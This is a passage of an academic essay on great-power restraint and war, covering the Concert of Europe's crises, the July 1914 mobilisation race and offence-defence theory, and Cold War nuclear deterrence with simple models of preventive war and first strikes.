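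No coalition was ready to stop Alexander, so deterrence can't explain his restraint. Slantchev says Russia was satisfied with the European settlement and would not risk it for gains in the Balkans. This is plausible but hard to distinguish from Jervis's claim that states held back to preserve the Concert. Nicholas I, who succeeded Alexander in 1825, inherited the same borders but took a much harder line. What leaders wanted, which Schroeder emphasizes, explains this change better than Russia's borders do.

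Canning decided that if Russia was going to act, Britain should act with it. Britain and Russia agreed in 1826 to seek self-government for Greece, and France joined them in 1827. All three promised to take no territory. Their fleets then destroyed an Ottoman and Egyptian fleet at Navarino, in a battle their governments had not planned. In 1828 Russia alone went to war with the Ottomans. It won and took land at the mouth of the Danube and on the Black Sea coast, but let the rest of the empire survive. Nicholas's advisers had told him that a weak Ottoman neighbour was better for Russia than a scramble for its lands. In 1830 the three powers made Greece independent and agreed to choose its king from outside their own royal families.

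Canning's method had only partly restrained Russia. Schroeder himself points to evidence that Russia exploited British cooperation for its own ends. The case fits predominance fairly well, since Britain and Russia, with French help, settled the matter while Austria and Prussia looked on. It also exposes a weakness in Slantchev's theory. He says that any Russian attempt to revise the territorial status quo would count against it, but he can exempt the gains of 1829 because the Vienna settlement did not cover Ottoman land. This makes the theory hardest to test in the region where Russia was most tempted to expand.

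### Belgium, 1830 to 1839

The Belgians rebelled against their Dutch king, William I, in 1830. Tsar Nicholas I of Russia wanted to put down the revolt and mobilised troops. Prussia sympathised with William. The Netherlands had been built partly to contain France, so France was pleased to see it break apart, and some French politicians hoped to annex Belgian land. Britain mainly wanted to keep France out.

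Here the territorial settlement restrained the powers much as Slantchev says. France warned that it would fight if Prussia intervened, and Prussia decided against it. The Russians could not reach Belgium without crossing Prussia, and a Polish uprising in November soon tied up their army. The French government believed that annexing much of Belgium would mean war with all the other powers, so King Louis-Philippe declined the Belgian throne for his son. The five powers met in London and agreed on an independent, neutral Belgium.

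William invaded in August 1831, and a French army prepared to drive him out. The other powers could not easily stop the French, so within days the London conference authorised the expedition in its own name, barred them from two towns and required them to leave once they had restored the armistice. The Dutch retreated when the French arrived. France asked for a small change to the border, dropped the request when Britain objected, and brought its army home. The next year the French returned, with British naval support, and forced the Dutch out of Antwerp. William accepted the separation in 1839.

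Jervis and Schroeder would both expect the conference and its promises of self-denial. The powers gave the French army a legal task and a date to leave, which made it easier for the others to tolerate the army and for France to withdraw it without looking beaten. But a threat of war backed those promises. Fear of revolution made Nicholas want to intervene, but it also gave Louis-Philippe a reason to keep the peace, because a revolution had just put him on the throne and he needed acceptance abroad. Predominance is again a poor explanation, since Nicholas had the largest army in Europe and wanted to restore Dutch rule but failed, though he might have tried harder if the Poles had not rebelled.

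### The Eastern crisis of 1840

Mehemet Ali governed Egypt in the sultan's name but ran it as his own state, and by the 1830s he also held Syria. In 1839 the sultan tried to take Syria back and lost. France wanted Mehemet Ali, its protégé, to keep his gains, while Britain wanted him out of Syria. Metternich hoped all five powers would act jointly, partly to stop Russia from rescuing the sultan on its own, as it had in 1833. Tsar Nicholas was willing to cooperate with Britain, especially if that would separate Britain from France.

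In July 1840 the other four powers agreed, without France, to offer Mehemet Ali hereditary rule over Egypt and lifetime rule over southern Syria, and to use force if he refused. The French were furious. Their prime minister, Adolphe Thiers, mobilised close to half a million men, hoping to win concessions by threatening the Rhine and northern Italy. British and Austrian forces landed in Syria anyway. Louis-Philippe would not fight, and in October he forced Thiers out. Mehemet Ali gave up Syria, and in 1841 France rejoined the other powers to sign a convention closing the Turkish straits to foreign warships in peacetime.

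Slantchev's theory predicts that France would test the alliance and retreat when it held. The quarrel was over Ottoman land, but the war France threatened would have begun on the borders drawn in 1815, where Austria and Prussia had strong reasons to resist. The predominance explanation also fits, because Britain and Russia were on the same side. Schroeder's rules fit less well. Lascurettes lists a norm against openly humiliating a great power, and the four powers had just done that to France, though they let it back in within a year. Exhaustion alone is a poor explanation of French caution 25 years after Waterloo. Jervis's point about revolution explains it better. A French king could fight all of Europe only by arming the nation, as the revolutionaries had in 1793, and that might have cost him his throne.

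Borders and threats explain well why France and Prussia showed restraint in the four crises, but not why Russia held back in 1821, when nobody was going to stop it. The Concert depended on its strongest members wanting it to continue, which no arrangement of borders could guarantee.

### How the Concert ended

Revolutions swept Europe in 1848. France became a republic, and a crowd in Vienna drove Metternich from office. Lascurettes argues that the Concert never recovered. The last of its founders had gone, and their successors had less experience of working together. They also worried more about public opinion, and the public had little patience for concessions to foreign governments.

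But the system survived the revolutions themselves. Russian troops helped Austria defeat the Hungarians in 1849 and then left. Russia, with British and French support, also pressed Prussia to stop its war against Denmark over the duchy of Schleswig. In 1850 Austria threatened war over a Prussian plan to unite much of Germany, and Prussia backed down.

The Crimean War did much more damage. It grew out of a dispute between France and Russia over the rights of Christians in the Ottoman Empire. Napoleon III, who had made himself emperor of France in 1852, wanted to break up the coalition that had contained France since 1815. Nicholas counted on Austrian gratitude for his help in Hungary and did not expect Britain and France to fight together. In July 1853 he occupied Ottoman territory on the lower Danube. The other four powers drafted a compromise, which Russia accepted, but the sultan demanded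 changes and declared war in October. Britain and France joined the sultan in March 1854. Austria stayed out of the fighting but forced the Russians to leave the Danube, which angered Nicholas and earned Austria little thanks from Britain and France.

Müller sees the Crimean War as two members of the Concert punishing a third for abandoning restraint. If so, the punishment ruined the system it was meant to protect. The peace of 1856 barred Russia from keeping a fleet on the Black Sea, and Russia now wanted to overturn the settlement it had once defended. Russia did not intervene when France and Sardinia defeated Austria in 1859, or when Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71.

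EHNE, by contrast, treats the peace congress of 1856 as the Concert's high point, because the Crimean War had not spread across Europe, and blames the later decline on nationalism. Slantchev counters by comparing the two wars over Schleswig. German nationalists claimed the duchy in both 1848 and 1864, and each time a new Danish constitution provoked the fighting. Prussia stopped when Russia threatened it in the first war, but no such threat came in the second, and Prussia and Austria took Schleswig from Denmark.

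The comparison is useful but imperfect, because by 1864 Prussia had a stronger army and a bolder leader in Otto von Bismarck, and Austria had changed sides. Nationalism also gave Prussia much of its reason to fight, but that reason had existed in 1848, so Slantchev's account of lost enforcement threats better explains why the settlement collapsed when it did. His account explains less well why Russia turned against the settlement, which requires Schroeder's point that Britain and France had broken the Concert's first rule by humiliating another great power.

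Slantchev doubts that the Concert could have contained Prussia for much longer even without the Crimean War. In 1815 the Rhineland looked like poor compensation for Prussia's losses in Poland, but fifty years later the region's coal and industry were making Prussia one of the strongest states in Europe. The borders matched the distribution of power when the diplomats drew them, but nobody had a peaceful way to redraw them when power shifted.

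Müller argues that the Concert lasted until 1914 and notes that it met most often between 1849 and 1869. But several great-power wars broke out in those years, so frequent meetings are poor evidence that the powers were restraining one another.

### Who paid for it

Small states benefited from the peace but had little say in the order that protected them. According to Lascurettes, no European state disappeared between 1815 and 1859, unlike in the decades before. But when the powers told the king of Saxony how much of his country he would lose, they made it clear that they wanted "not to have his opinion, but his consent". They also gave the old republic of Genoa to Sardinia, and the London conference imposed terms on the Belgians as well as the Dutch.

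Liberals and nationalists often fared worse. Austria suppressed revolts in several Italian states, and in 1823 a French army restored the Spanish king's absolute rule with the approval of the three eastern powers. Russia crushed the Polish uprising of 1830 and 1831, and no other great power intervened. The powers did not extend their restraint to peoples outside Europe either. France began conquering Algeria in 1830, the same year it acted cautiously over Belgium.

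The count of surviving states also leaves out Cracow, a small Polish republic that the powers had created at Vienna and placed under Austrian, Prussian and Russian protection. In 1846, after another Polish rising, Austria annexed it with the consent of the other two protectors. The British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, objected that nobody could change the Vienna settlement without the agreement of all its signatories, but Austria kept Cracow.

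## Alliances, mobilisation and the war of 1914

For 43 years after Prussia and its German allies defeated France in 1871, no European great power fought another. This peace lasted slightly longer than the one that followed Napoleon's defeat. It ended in the eight days from 28 July to 4 August 1914, when all five of the old great powers went to war. The two sides were evenly enough matched to fight for more than four years, so a rough balance of power had not prevented the war.

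One explanation for the war is that armies could now assemble very quickly and leaders believed whoever attacked would win. Scholars have built a general theory of war around this idea but still disagree about how well it fits 1914.

### From Bismarck's alliances to two blocs

Prussia's victory created the German Empire, which annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine from France. Bismarck, now the German chancellor, expected the French to want revenge and tried to keep them from finding an ally. In 1879 he promised to defend Austria-Hungary against Russia. According to *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence*, he wanted partly to deter Russia and partly to encourage Austria to settle its quarrel with Russia over the Balkans. By 1881 all three empires had formed a league. Italy allied with Germany and Austria in 1882. When Austria and Russia fell out again, Bismarck signed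 a secret treaty with Russia in 1887.

Bismarck left office in 1890, and his successors let the Russian treaty lapse. By 1894 Russia had allied with France. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, but it did not promise to fight for either. EHNE points out that only the German-Austrian and Franco-Russian alliances were truly binding militarily. Those two alone made changing sides much harder than in 1756, when Britain dropped Austria and allied with Prussia. If Germany lost Austria, it had no other great power to rely on, and France was in the same position with Russia.

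The powers still sometimes consulted each other. In 1912 and 1913 their ambassadors met in London and helped to stop two wars in the Balkans from spreading.

### Armies on a timetable

In peacetime the continental powers kept only a fraction of their soldiers in uniform. To mobilise, a government recalled its reservists, equipped them and sent them to the frontier by train, following a schedule that staff officers had spent years preparing. Mobilisation could multiply an army's strength in about two weeks. A country that finished first would face a much weaker enemy for a few days.

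Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. Its generals planned to send most of the army through Belgium, defeat France in about six weeks, and then move east before Russia was ready. The route ran through Liège, a railway junction with tunnels and bridges that the Germans needed intact. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, intended to seize the city by surprise as soon as war began. So German mobilisation led almost at once to the invasion of a neutral country, whereas other armies could mobilise and then wait at the border.

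The plan also relied on Russia mobilising slowly. In 1913 and 1914 Russia adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent over four years, and it was using French loans to build railways towards the German border. By 1917 Russia might be able to mobilise in less than the six weeks the plan allowed.

### July 1914

On 28 June a Bosnian Serb killed Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne. Austria blamed Serbia and wanted to crush it, and in early July Germany promised its support whatever Russia did. Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on the 28th, although Serbia had accepted most of its demands. Russia, which saw itself as Serbia's protector, began preliminary mobilisation measures on the night of 25 July, then ordered partial mobilisation on the 29th and full mobilisation on the 30th. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France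 on the 3rd. It invaded Belgium on the 4th, and Britain declared war on Germany that day.

Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, collected evidence that leaders feared even a short delay in mobilising. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, told the cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought that falling behind Russia would leave East and West Prussia at its mercy. Russian officials remembered that Austria had mobilised troops near their border in 1912 without their noticing, and they hoped to mobilise in secret too. But on the morning of 31 July the German ambassador walked into the Russian foreign ministry carrying one of the red posters that announced the call-up.

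Rivals usually found out quickly when a state mobilised. Russia ordered full mobilisation at six in the evening on 30 July. Berlin had reliable confirmation by 11.45 the next morning and ordered its own preliminary measures at one o'clock. Van Evera estimates that a government could gain a lead of two to four days at most by mobilising first. That lead would have mattered little if defenders could hold their ground, but many leaders did not believe they could.

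The rush left little time for the old methods of consultation. In 1820 Austria had spent months seeking approval before it marched on Naples. In 1914 Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, proposed a conference only days before the armies began to move, and Bethmann pretended to go along with it. Governments also had trouble believing each other's warnings. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) points out that German leaders discounted Russian threats because Russia had reason to sound tough even if it meant to back down. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

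On 1 August a mistaken report from London suggested that Britain might keep France neutral. The Kaiser told Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and the western plan went ahead. A general from the railway staff later argued in a book that the trains could have been turned around.

### When attack has the advantage

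Jervis set out the theory scholars most often use to explain these pressures. By his definition, attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He divides this offence-defence balance into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If it can spend less, each response in an arms race can be smaller than the last, and the race dies down. The second, which matters most in a crisis, is whether states do better to strike first or to wait, given the forces they already have.

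Jervis also asks whether states can tell forces built for attack from those built for defence. Fixed guns and fortresses cannot occupy a neighbour's land. Russia's railways used a wider gauge than Germany's, which made an invasion harder without threatening anybody. If states can protect themselves with measures like these, peaceful ones can recognise each other, and they get some warning when a neighbour starts to buy weapons suited to attack. Together the two variables produce four cases.

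| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous. States must threaten others to protect themselves. | A security dilemma remains, but states can usually all be fairly safe. |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states get some warning. | Doubly stable. States can protect themselves without alarming others. |

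In 1914 the same army could defend a border or cross it, so other states could not tell which it was for. Most leaders also thought attackers had the advantage, which would have been the most dangerous combination. In fact, trenches, barbed wire and machine guns favoured defenders. Jervis argues that if leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

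The best evidence for his argument may be how the navies behaved. Naval officers knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns made it very dangerous to attack a fleet in harbour, so each navy prepared to defend itself. The armies raced to attack, even though they served the same governments in the same quarrels.

Van Evera calls the belief in attack a "cult of the offensive". Bismarck's wars had been short and decisive, and European officers paid more attention to them than to later wars in South Africa and Manchuria, where entrenched defenders did great damage. Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, argued that better guns helped the attacker. In his example, 2,000 men attack 1,000. If everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. Foch did not account for the attackers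 crossing open ground while the defenders are in a trench.

Van Evera argues that such beliefs make states more dangerous. Conquest looks easier, and security seems to require more territory. Striking first looks more valuable, and so does fighting before a rival grows stronger. Governments present each other with faits accomplis instead of negotiating, and they hide their plans, which makes it harder for others to see where the danger lies. Germany, for example, carefully concealed its plan for Liège. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, later tested the theory on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States, and concluded that it explained a wide range of cases.

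### Why allies follow, and why they hold back

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international politics, noticed that states in a world of several great powers tend to make two opposite mistakes with their allies. They either follow a reckless ally into war because losing it would endanger them, or leave others to stop an aggressor. This second mistake, a form of free-riding, had weakened the coalitions against Napoleon. Waltz thought the first mistake led to the First World War and the second to the Second, but he did not explain how to tell which one to expect.

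Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, argue that how allies respond to a threat depends on whether they believe attack or defence is stronger. If attack looks stronger, an ally may collapse before help arrives, so its partners feel they must join in immediately. They call this chain-ganging, after prisoners chained together. If defence looks stronger, an ally can probably hold out, and its partners can leave the fighting to it. In the 1930s, British and French leaders remembered the trenches and expected defence to dominate again. Each hoped that another country would do most to contain Hitler.

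The argument is persuasive but rests on little evidence, since Waltz's puzzle came from the same two wars that Christensen and Snyder use to solve it. Dominic Tierney's *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) denies that chain-ganging caused the First World War at all. In their reply, *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914*, Christensen and Snyder said they had been explaining why the war spread across Europe, not why it began. That substantially limits the theory. Germany had more than three weeks to restrain Austria between promising its support and the Austrian declaration of war, and for most of that time it urged Austria to hurry, so Austria did not drag it unwillingly into the crisis. Zagare's *After Sarajevo* uses a game-theory model to explain why Germany would give a weaker partner so much control over German policy.

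Britain tried to deter Germany while restraining its own friends, France and Russia, and it failed at both. A firm promise to fight might have deterred Germany, but it might also have made France and Russia less willing to compromise. Refusing to make that promise would have restrained them but encouraged Germany.

Alliances help large wars to grow. Vasquez and Rundlett (2016), as reported in Peace Science Digest, found that 95 per cent of the participants in the First World War already had alliances, and concluded that alliances are a necessary condition for wars among many states. They are not a sufficient one, since the two binding alliances of 1914 had existed for twenty years without a general war. States that expect to fight also look for allies, so alliances may be partly a result of the danger of war.

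### Can anyone measure the balance?

Critics object that the theory is useful only if someone can tell whether attack or defence has the advantage before a war shows it. Jack Levy argued in 1984 that scholars had defined the balance between them in too many different ways to measure it consistently. The same weapon can also serve both attack and defence. At a disarmament conference between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive. Even a fortress can help an aggressor by protecting one border while the aggressor's army crosses another.

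Jervis accepts much of this but thinks some distinctions still hold. Most delegates at the interwar conferences could agree that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. A defender might need tanks too, but mainly because the other side had them.

Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann answered the problem of measurement in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998). They define the balance as the ratio between the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory and the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker must spend three dollars to overcome each dollar of defence, the ratio is three to one and defence has a large advantage. They measure the balance for a particular pair of states, including the geography between them, and assume that both sides use their forces as well as possible. Military planners already make similar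 estimates when they plan campaigns. Assuming the best use of forces also separates the real balance from what leaders believe it to be, and without that distinction we could not say that the leaders of 1914 were wrong about it.

Stephen Biddle argues in *Rebuilding the Foundations of Offense-Defense Theory* (2001) that how armies use their weapons matters more than the weapons themselves. In 1915 and 1916, attackers on the Western Front lost huge numbers of men for a few miles of ground. In March 1918, the Germans advanced about forty miles in two weeks with hardly any tanks, largely because they had learned to coordinate short, intense bombardments with small groups of infantry that moved from cover to cover. Biddle keeps offense-defense theory but puts tactics and training at its centre. This probably makes the theory more accurate, but it also makes the balance between offense and defense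 harder for a rival to judge, because a government can count guns much more easily than it can assess how well soldiers will use them.

Fearon raises a more basic doubt about whether an advantage for attack makes war more likely. The "advantage" might mean that wars end in total victory or total defeat instead of stalemate, and a government that cares most about survival could find such a war too risky to start. In his analysis, states become unable to settle only when attacking improves their own chances of winning.

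In *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* (2007), Keir Lieber rejects the standard reading of 1914. He argues that German leaders expected a long and bloody war and chose it anyway because they wanted to dominate Europe. Moltke had warned the Kaiser years earlier that the next war would be long and exhausting, but the Bavarian envoy in Berlin reported during the crisis that the general staff expected to beat France in four weeks. Some of Van Evera's quotations need care because they come from collections of German sayings that Germany's enemies published during the war. His evidence from cabinet discussions and military correspondence is stronger, and it shows that officers and ministers in several countries thought a few days could be decisive. People can believe that and still fear a long war if the first battles go badly.

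Neither Glaser and Kaufmann's reply nor Biddle's does much to answer Lieber, since a good measure of the offence-defence balance cannot show what German leaders wanted.

### The arithmetic of preventive war

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows when a declining state is better off starting a preventive war. Two states share a prize worth 1 this year and 1 next year. The declining state would win a war this year with probability *p*, but a war next year with probability only *p* − *d*. War reduces each side's payoff by *c* in whichever year it happens, and the winner takes the whole prize from then on. In any year without a war, the rising state proposes how to divide the prize.

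If the declining state fights now, it can expect 2*p* − *c*. If it waits, the most it can receive this year is the whole prize, worth 1. Next year the rising state will offer only enough to make war not worth fighting, which is *p* − *d* − *c*. The declining state does better by fighting now if

2*p* − *c* > 1 + *p* − *d* − *c*, which simplifies to *p* + *d* > 1.

The losses from a war don't affect the declining state's choice between fighting now and waiting, because it bears them either way. It can suffer them by fighting this year, or accept a worse settlement next year from a rival that knows it wants to avoid a war.

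Suppose *p* is 0.7 and *c* is 0.1, so fighting now is worth 1.3. If *d* is 0.2, waiting can be worth as much as 1.4, and the rising state can keep the peace by giving up at least 0.9 of this year's prize. If *d* is 0.4, waiting is worth at most 1.2, so no offer is good enough.

Both states would still prefer a deal that gave the declining state 0.7 in each year. The declining state would get 1.4 instead of the 1.3 it could expect from a war, and the rising state would get 0.6 instead of 0.5. But next year the rising state could offer only 0.2 without provoking a war, so its promise of 0.7 is not credible. This is a pure commitment problem, because neither side has misjudged the other's strength or intentions. The result also depends on who makes the offers. If the declining state could make next year's proposal, it could keep 0.4, and waiting would again be worth up to 1.4.

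A longer future makes the problem worse. If the prize lasted for ten years after the shift instead of one, the condition would become *p* + 10*d* > 1, and even a state with a 50% chance of winning would fight over a loss of more than 0.05. This seems too pessimistic, since Britain let the United States overtake it without a war. Powell's (2006) more general condition, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, is that bargaining fails when power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. If a war would permanently destroy a fifth of the prize, for example, a patient state will fight only if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points.

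Powell shows that an advantage in striking first can cause war in the same way. A state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, so waiting shifts power to the rival. With the same losses from war, patient states cannot settle if striking first rather than being struck first raises the chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

According to Fearon, the declining state may fear only the peace terms it will have to accept later, not a future attack. He also suggests that a rising state can sometimes avoid war by giving away part of what makes it stronger, which is one way to understand the eighteenth-century practice of compensation. A state can hand over a province this way. Russia could have slowed its railway construction, but it could not have transferred its growing population to Germany.

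### Did Germany fight because it feared Russia?

German leaders described their position in similar terms. In May 1914 Moltke told Jagow that Germany was still a match for its enemies but would not be in two or three years. Jagow wrote in July that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not avoid one if the occasion arose. Bethmann said during the war that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". Russia could not easily have reassured them, because even a sincere promise to leave Austria alone in the Balkans would have meant little once Russia was strong enough to break it.

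Yet fear of decline doesn't explain the timing very well. Moltke told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better", but Germany waited more than a year and a half while Russia grew stronger. At the start of the July crisis, German leaders also seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands. Fearon therefore concludes that preventive thinking made Berlin much more willing to risk a war but didn't cause the war by itself. He has similar doubts about pre-emption. The powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July, and worries about striking first came late in the crisis. These worries probably reduced the room for a settlement without removing it.

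The German historian Fritz Fischer and his followers think ambition explains the war better than fear does. Van Evera (2018), in *Origins of World War I, Part II*, summarises their view as that Germany wanted and sought the war, or that its actions caused it. They can point to the German foreign secretary's admission in 1910 that no other country was likely to start a war. Marc Trachtenberg and other historians dispute Fischer's account, and an H-Diplo/ISSF forum on Trachtenberg's work notes that scholars still disagree after more than a century.

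Germany's fear and ambition are hard to separate, partly because the case for preventive war is the same whether a state wants safety or an empire. The difference matters more for what could have prevented the war. If Germany was mainly afraid, slower mobilisation, a better understanding of defence or a believable Russian promise might have been enough. If it wanted to dominate Europe, those measures might only have led it to wait for a better opportunity.

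## Nuclear deterrence and the survivable second strike, 1945 to 1991

Many leaders in 1914 wrongly believed that whoever attacked first would win. The atomic bomb seemed to make that belief true. One aircraft could now destroy a city, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, called it "a weapon for aggressors". Yet the United States and the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949, competed for more than forty years without going to war with each other.

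The strategist Bernard Brodie gave an early explanation of how this could happen. In *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) pointed out that Oppenheimer had assumed that an attacker need not fear retaliation. A state that destroyed its rival's cities would gain little if it lost its own a few hours or days later. Retaliation did not have to be certain, as long as the attacker thought there was a good chance of it. Brodie concluded that the chief purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, must now be to avert them. The first step was to make sure the United States could hit back.

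By the late 1950s many people thought deterrence had become automatic. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that a Soviet attack would be folly even if the Soviets had ten thousand nuclear missiles and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, disagreed. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), he estimated that each bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving such an attack, even if all ten stood at separate bases in very strong shelters. The essay reached a wide audience when *Foreign Affairs* published a version in 1959.

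Wohlstetter argued that a state deters an attack with the weapons it would have left afterwards. Strategists call these weapons a survivable second strike if they could still inflict unacceptable damage. Such a force could deter an attack only if it was affordable and safe to run in peacetime and could survive a first strike, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its targets.

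### Fear of being second

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether fear alone could start a war that neither side wanted. He imagined a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to. An attack made for that reason is called pre-emptive.

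In a simplified version of Schelling's model, peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim. Suppose there is a probability *P* that the other side will attack without good reason, through madness or accident. Waiting is then worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*. Waiting is better as long as

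*P* < 1 − *h*.

If *h* is 0.5, a government should wait unless the risk of attack is above 50 per cent. If *h* is 0.9, it should strike once the risk passes 10 per cent.

Schelling found that between calm governments that both know the risks, each side's fear of the other's fear does not push the danger steadily higher. Either the original risk is already high enough to justify an attack, or both hold back. Fear does build on itself when governments depend on warning systems that make mistakes. A frightened government can act on weaker evidence, which makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to launch its missiles over a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and may do the same.

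The remedy was to make a surprise attack less rewarding by protecting the weapons that would retaliate. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, a later edition) argues that a missile accurate enough to hit the enemy's own weapons (counterforce) gives its owner a reason to strike first, while one that can hit only cities does not. He therefore thought Americans should be glad if the Soviet Union also had missile submarines that nobody could find.

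### Bombers, silos and submarines

Both superpowers spread their weapons among bombers, underground silos and submarines. A bomber could take off at the first warning and still turn back, but most bombers were on the ground at any given time. Wohlstetter reported that American bombers flew an average of 31 of the 732 hours in a month. Missiles in concrete silos were harder to destroy and could launch within minutes, but the silos could not move, and nobody could recall a missile once it was fired. Submarines could hide in the ocean, but it was difficult to get orders to them because an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the transmitters.

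Missiles are useless if nobody is left to order their launch. Brodie worried in 1946 that a single bomb on Washington could throw the country into confusion, because the president, his successors and the top commanders all worked there. From 1961 to 1990 the United States always had a general in the air, aboard an aircraft equipped to command its nuclear forces.

The Soviet Union had more trouble arranging for someone to order a launch if its leader was killed. Austin Long, a nuclear policy analyst, explains in the *Book Review Roundtable* on Jervis's later work, introduced by Francis Gavin, that the Communist Party would not delegate the decision to soldiers. It also had no clear rule about who could give the order if its general secretary died. The Soviets eventually built Perimetr, a semi-automatic system that could permit a launch under certain conditions without further orders once the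 leaders had switched it on.

### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and a warhead destroys its target with probability 0.8. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 at the other side's silos has none left, while the victim still has about 20.

Schelling showed that large missile forces are safer than small ones. In his example, a missile has an even chance of destroying its target, and the victim needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack. The attacker would need about 200 missiles to reduce a force of 200 to that level, about 800 to reduce a force of 400, and about 2,400 to reduce a force of 800. Cheating on an agreed limit is therefore more dangerous when the limit is low.

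Now give every missile ten warheads, each with its own target. With just 20 missiles the attacker can put two warheads on each silo. A silo survives both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the victim has about four missiles left while the attacker keeps 80. More generally, if an attacker sends *k* warheads at each silo from missiles that carry *m* each, it destroys more missiles than it uses whenever

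1 − 0.2^*k* > *k*/*m*.

This is impossible with one warhead per missile and easy with ten.

The four surviving missiles carry 40 warheads, twice as many as survived in the first case, and could destroy 40 cities. But the attacker has 800 warheads in reserve and can threaten to use them if the victim retaliates. The victim could avoid this position by launching as soon as its radars detect the attack, so that the incoming warheads hit empty silos, but then a false alarm could start a war.

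If each side also has five submarines that nobody can find, each with 16 ten-warhead missiles, the victim keeps 800 warheads at sea whatever happens to its silos. Even if the attacker sank four of the submarines, the fifth would carry 160. Destroying the silos no longer protects the attacker, so there is little reason to try. The danger is that a single discovery might reveal all five submarines at once.

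In the late 1970s, Americans worried that a Soviet first strike could destroy their missile silos, a danger politicians called the "window of vulnerability". By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had 308 heavy missiles that could carry ten warheads each, and about 210 of them would have been enough to aim two warheads at every American silo. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used Soviet data to show that the build-up could not seriously threaten American strategic forces. Even a perfect attack on the silos would not have destroyed the submarines at sea.

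### Cuba and the false alarms

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, only the United States had missile submarines at sea that its rival could not find. It also had several thousand other nuclear weapons it could use against the Soviet Union, which had only a few dozen missiles that could reach American cities from its own territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to narrow this gap. President Kennedy discovered them and imposed a naval blockade. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Wohlstetter had warned in 1958 that missiles like the Jupiters would be too exposed because they had to be based so close to Soviet territory.

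Kennedy had a huge advantage and still did not attack, which is good evidence for Brodie's view that a fair chance of retaliation is enough to deter. But although both leaders wanted to avoid war, neither fully controlled the people who could have started one. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. The same day, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, dissuaded him.

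Later false alarms tested the warning systems that Schelling had worried about. On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off before officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live system. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system showed five missiles on their way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that a real attack would begin with so few and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably caused the error.

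Schelling had written in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that nuclear forces should not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at a warning of attack. In 1979 the Americans could wait for confirmation because their submarines would survive even if the attack was real. Petrov's superiors had less reason to be confident that their own forces would survive. In both cases the warning system failed and people caught the mistake. This is only partly reassuring, because another officer might have believed the warning.

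### Peace at the top and war below

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what became known as the stability-instability paradox. If both sides know that an all-out nuclear war would be suicidal, each may feel freer to use force on a smaller scale, because it doubts that the other will escalate. The superpowers supported opposing sides in many wars, and each lost thousands of soldiers to enemies the other had armed, the Americans in Vietnam and the Soviets in Afghanistan.

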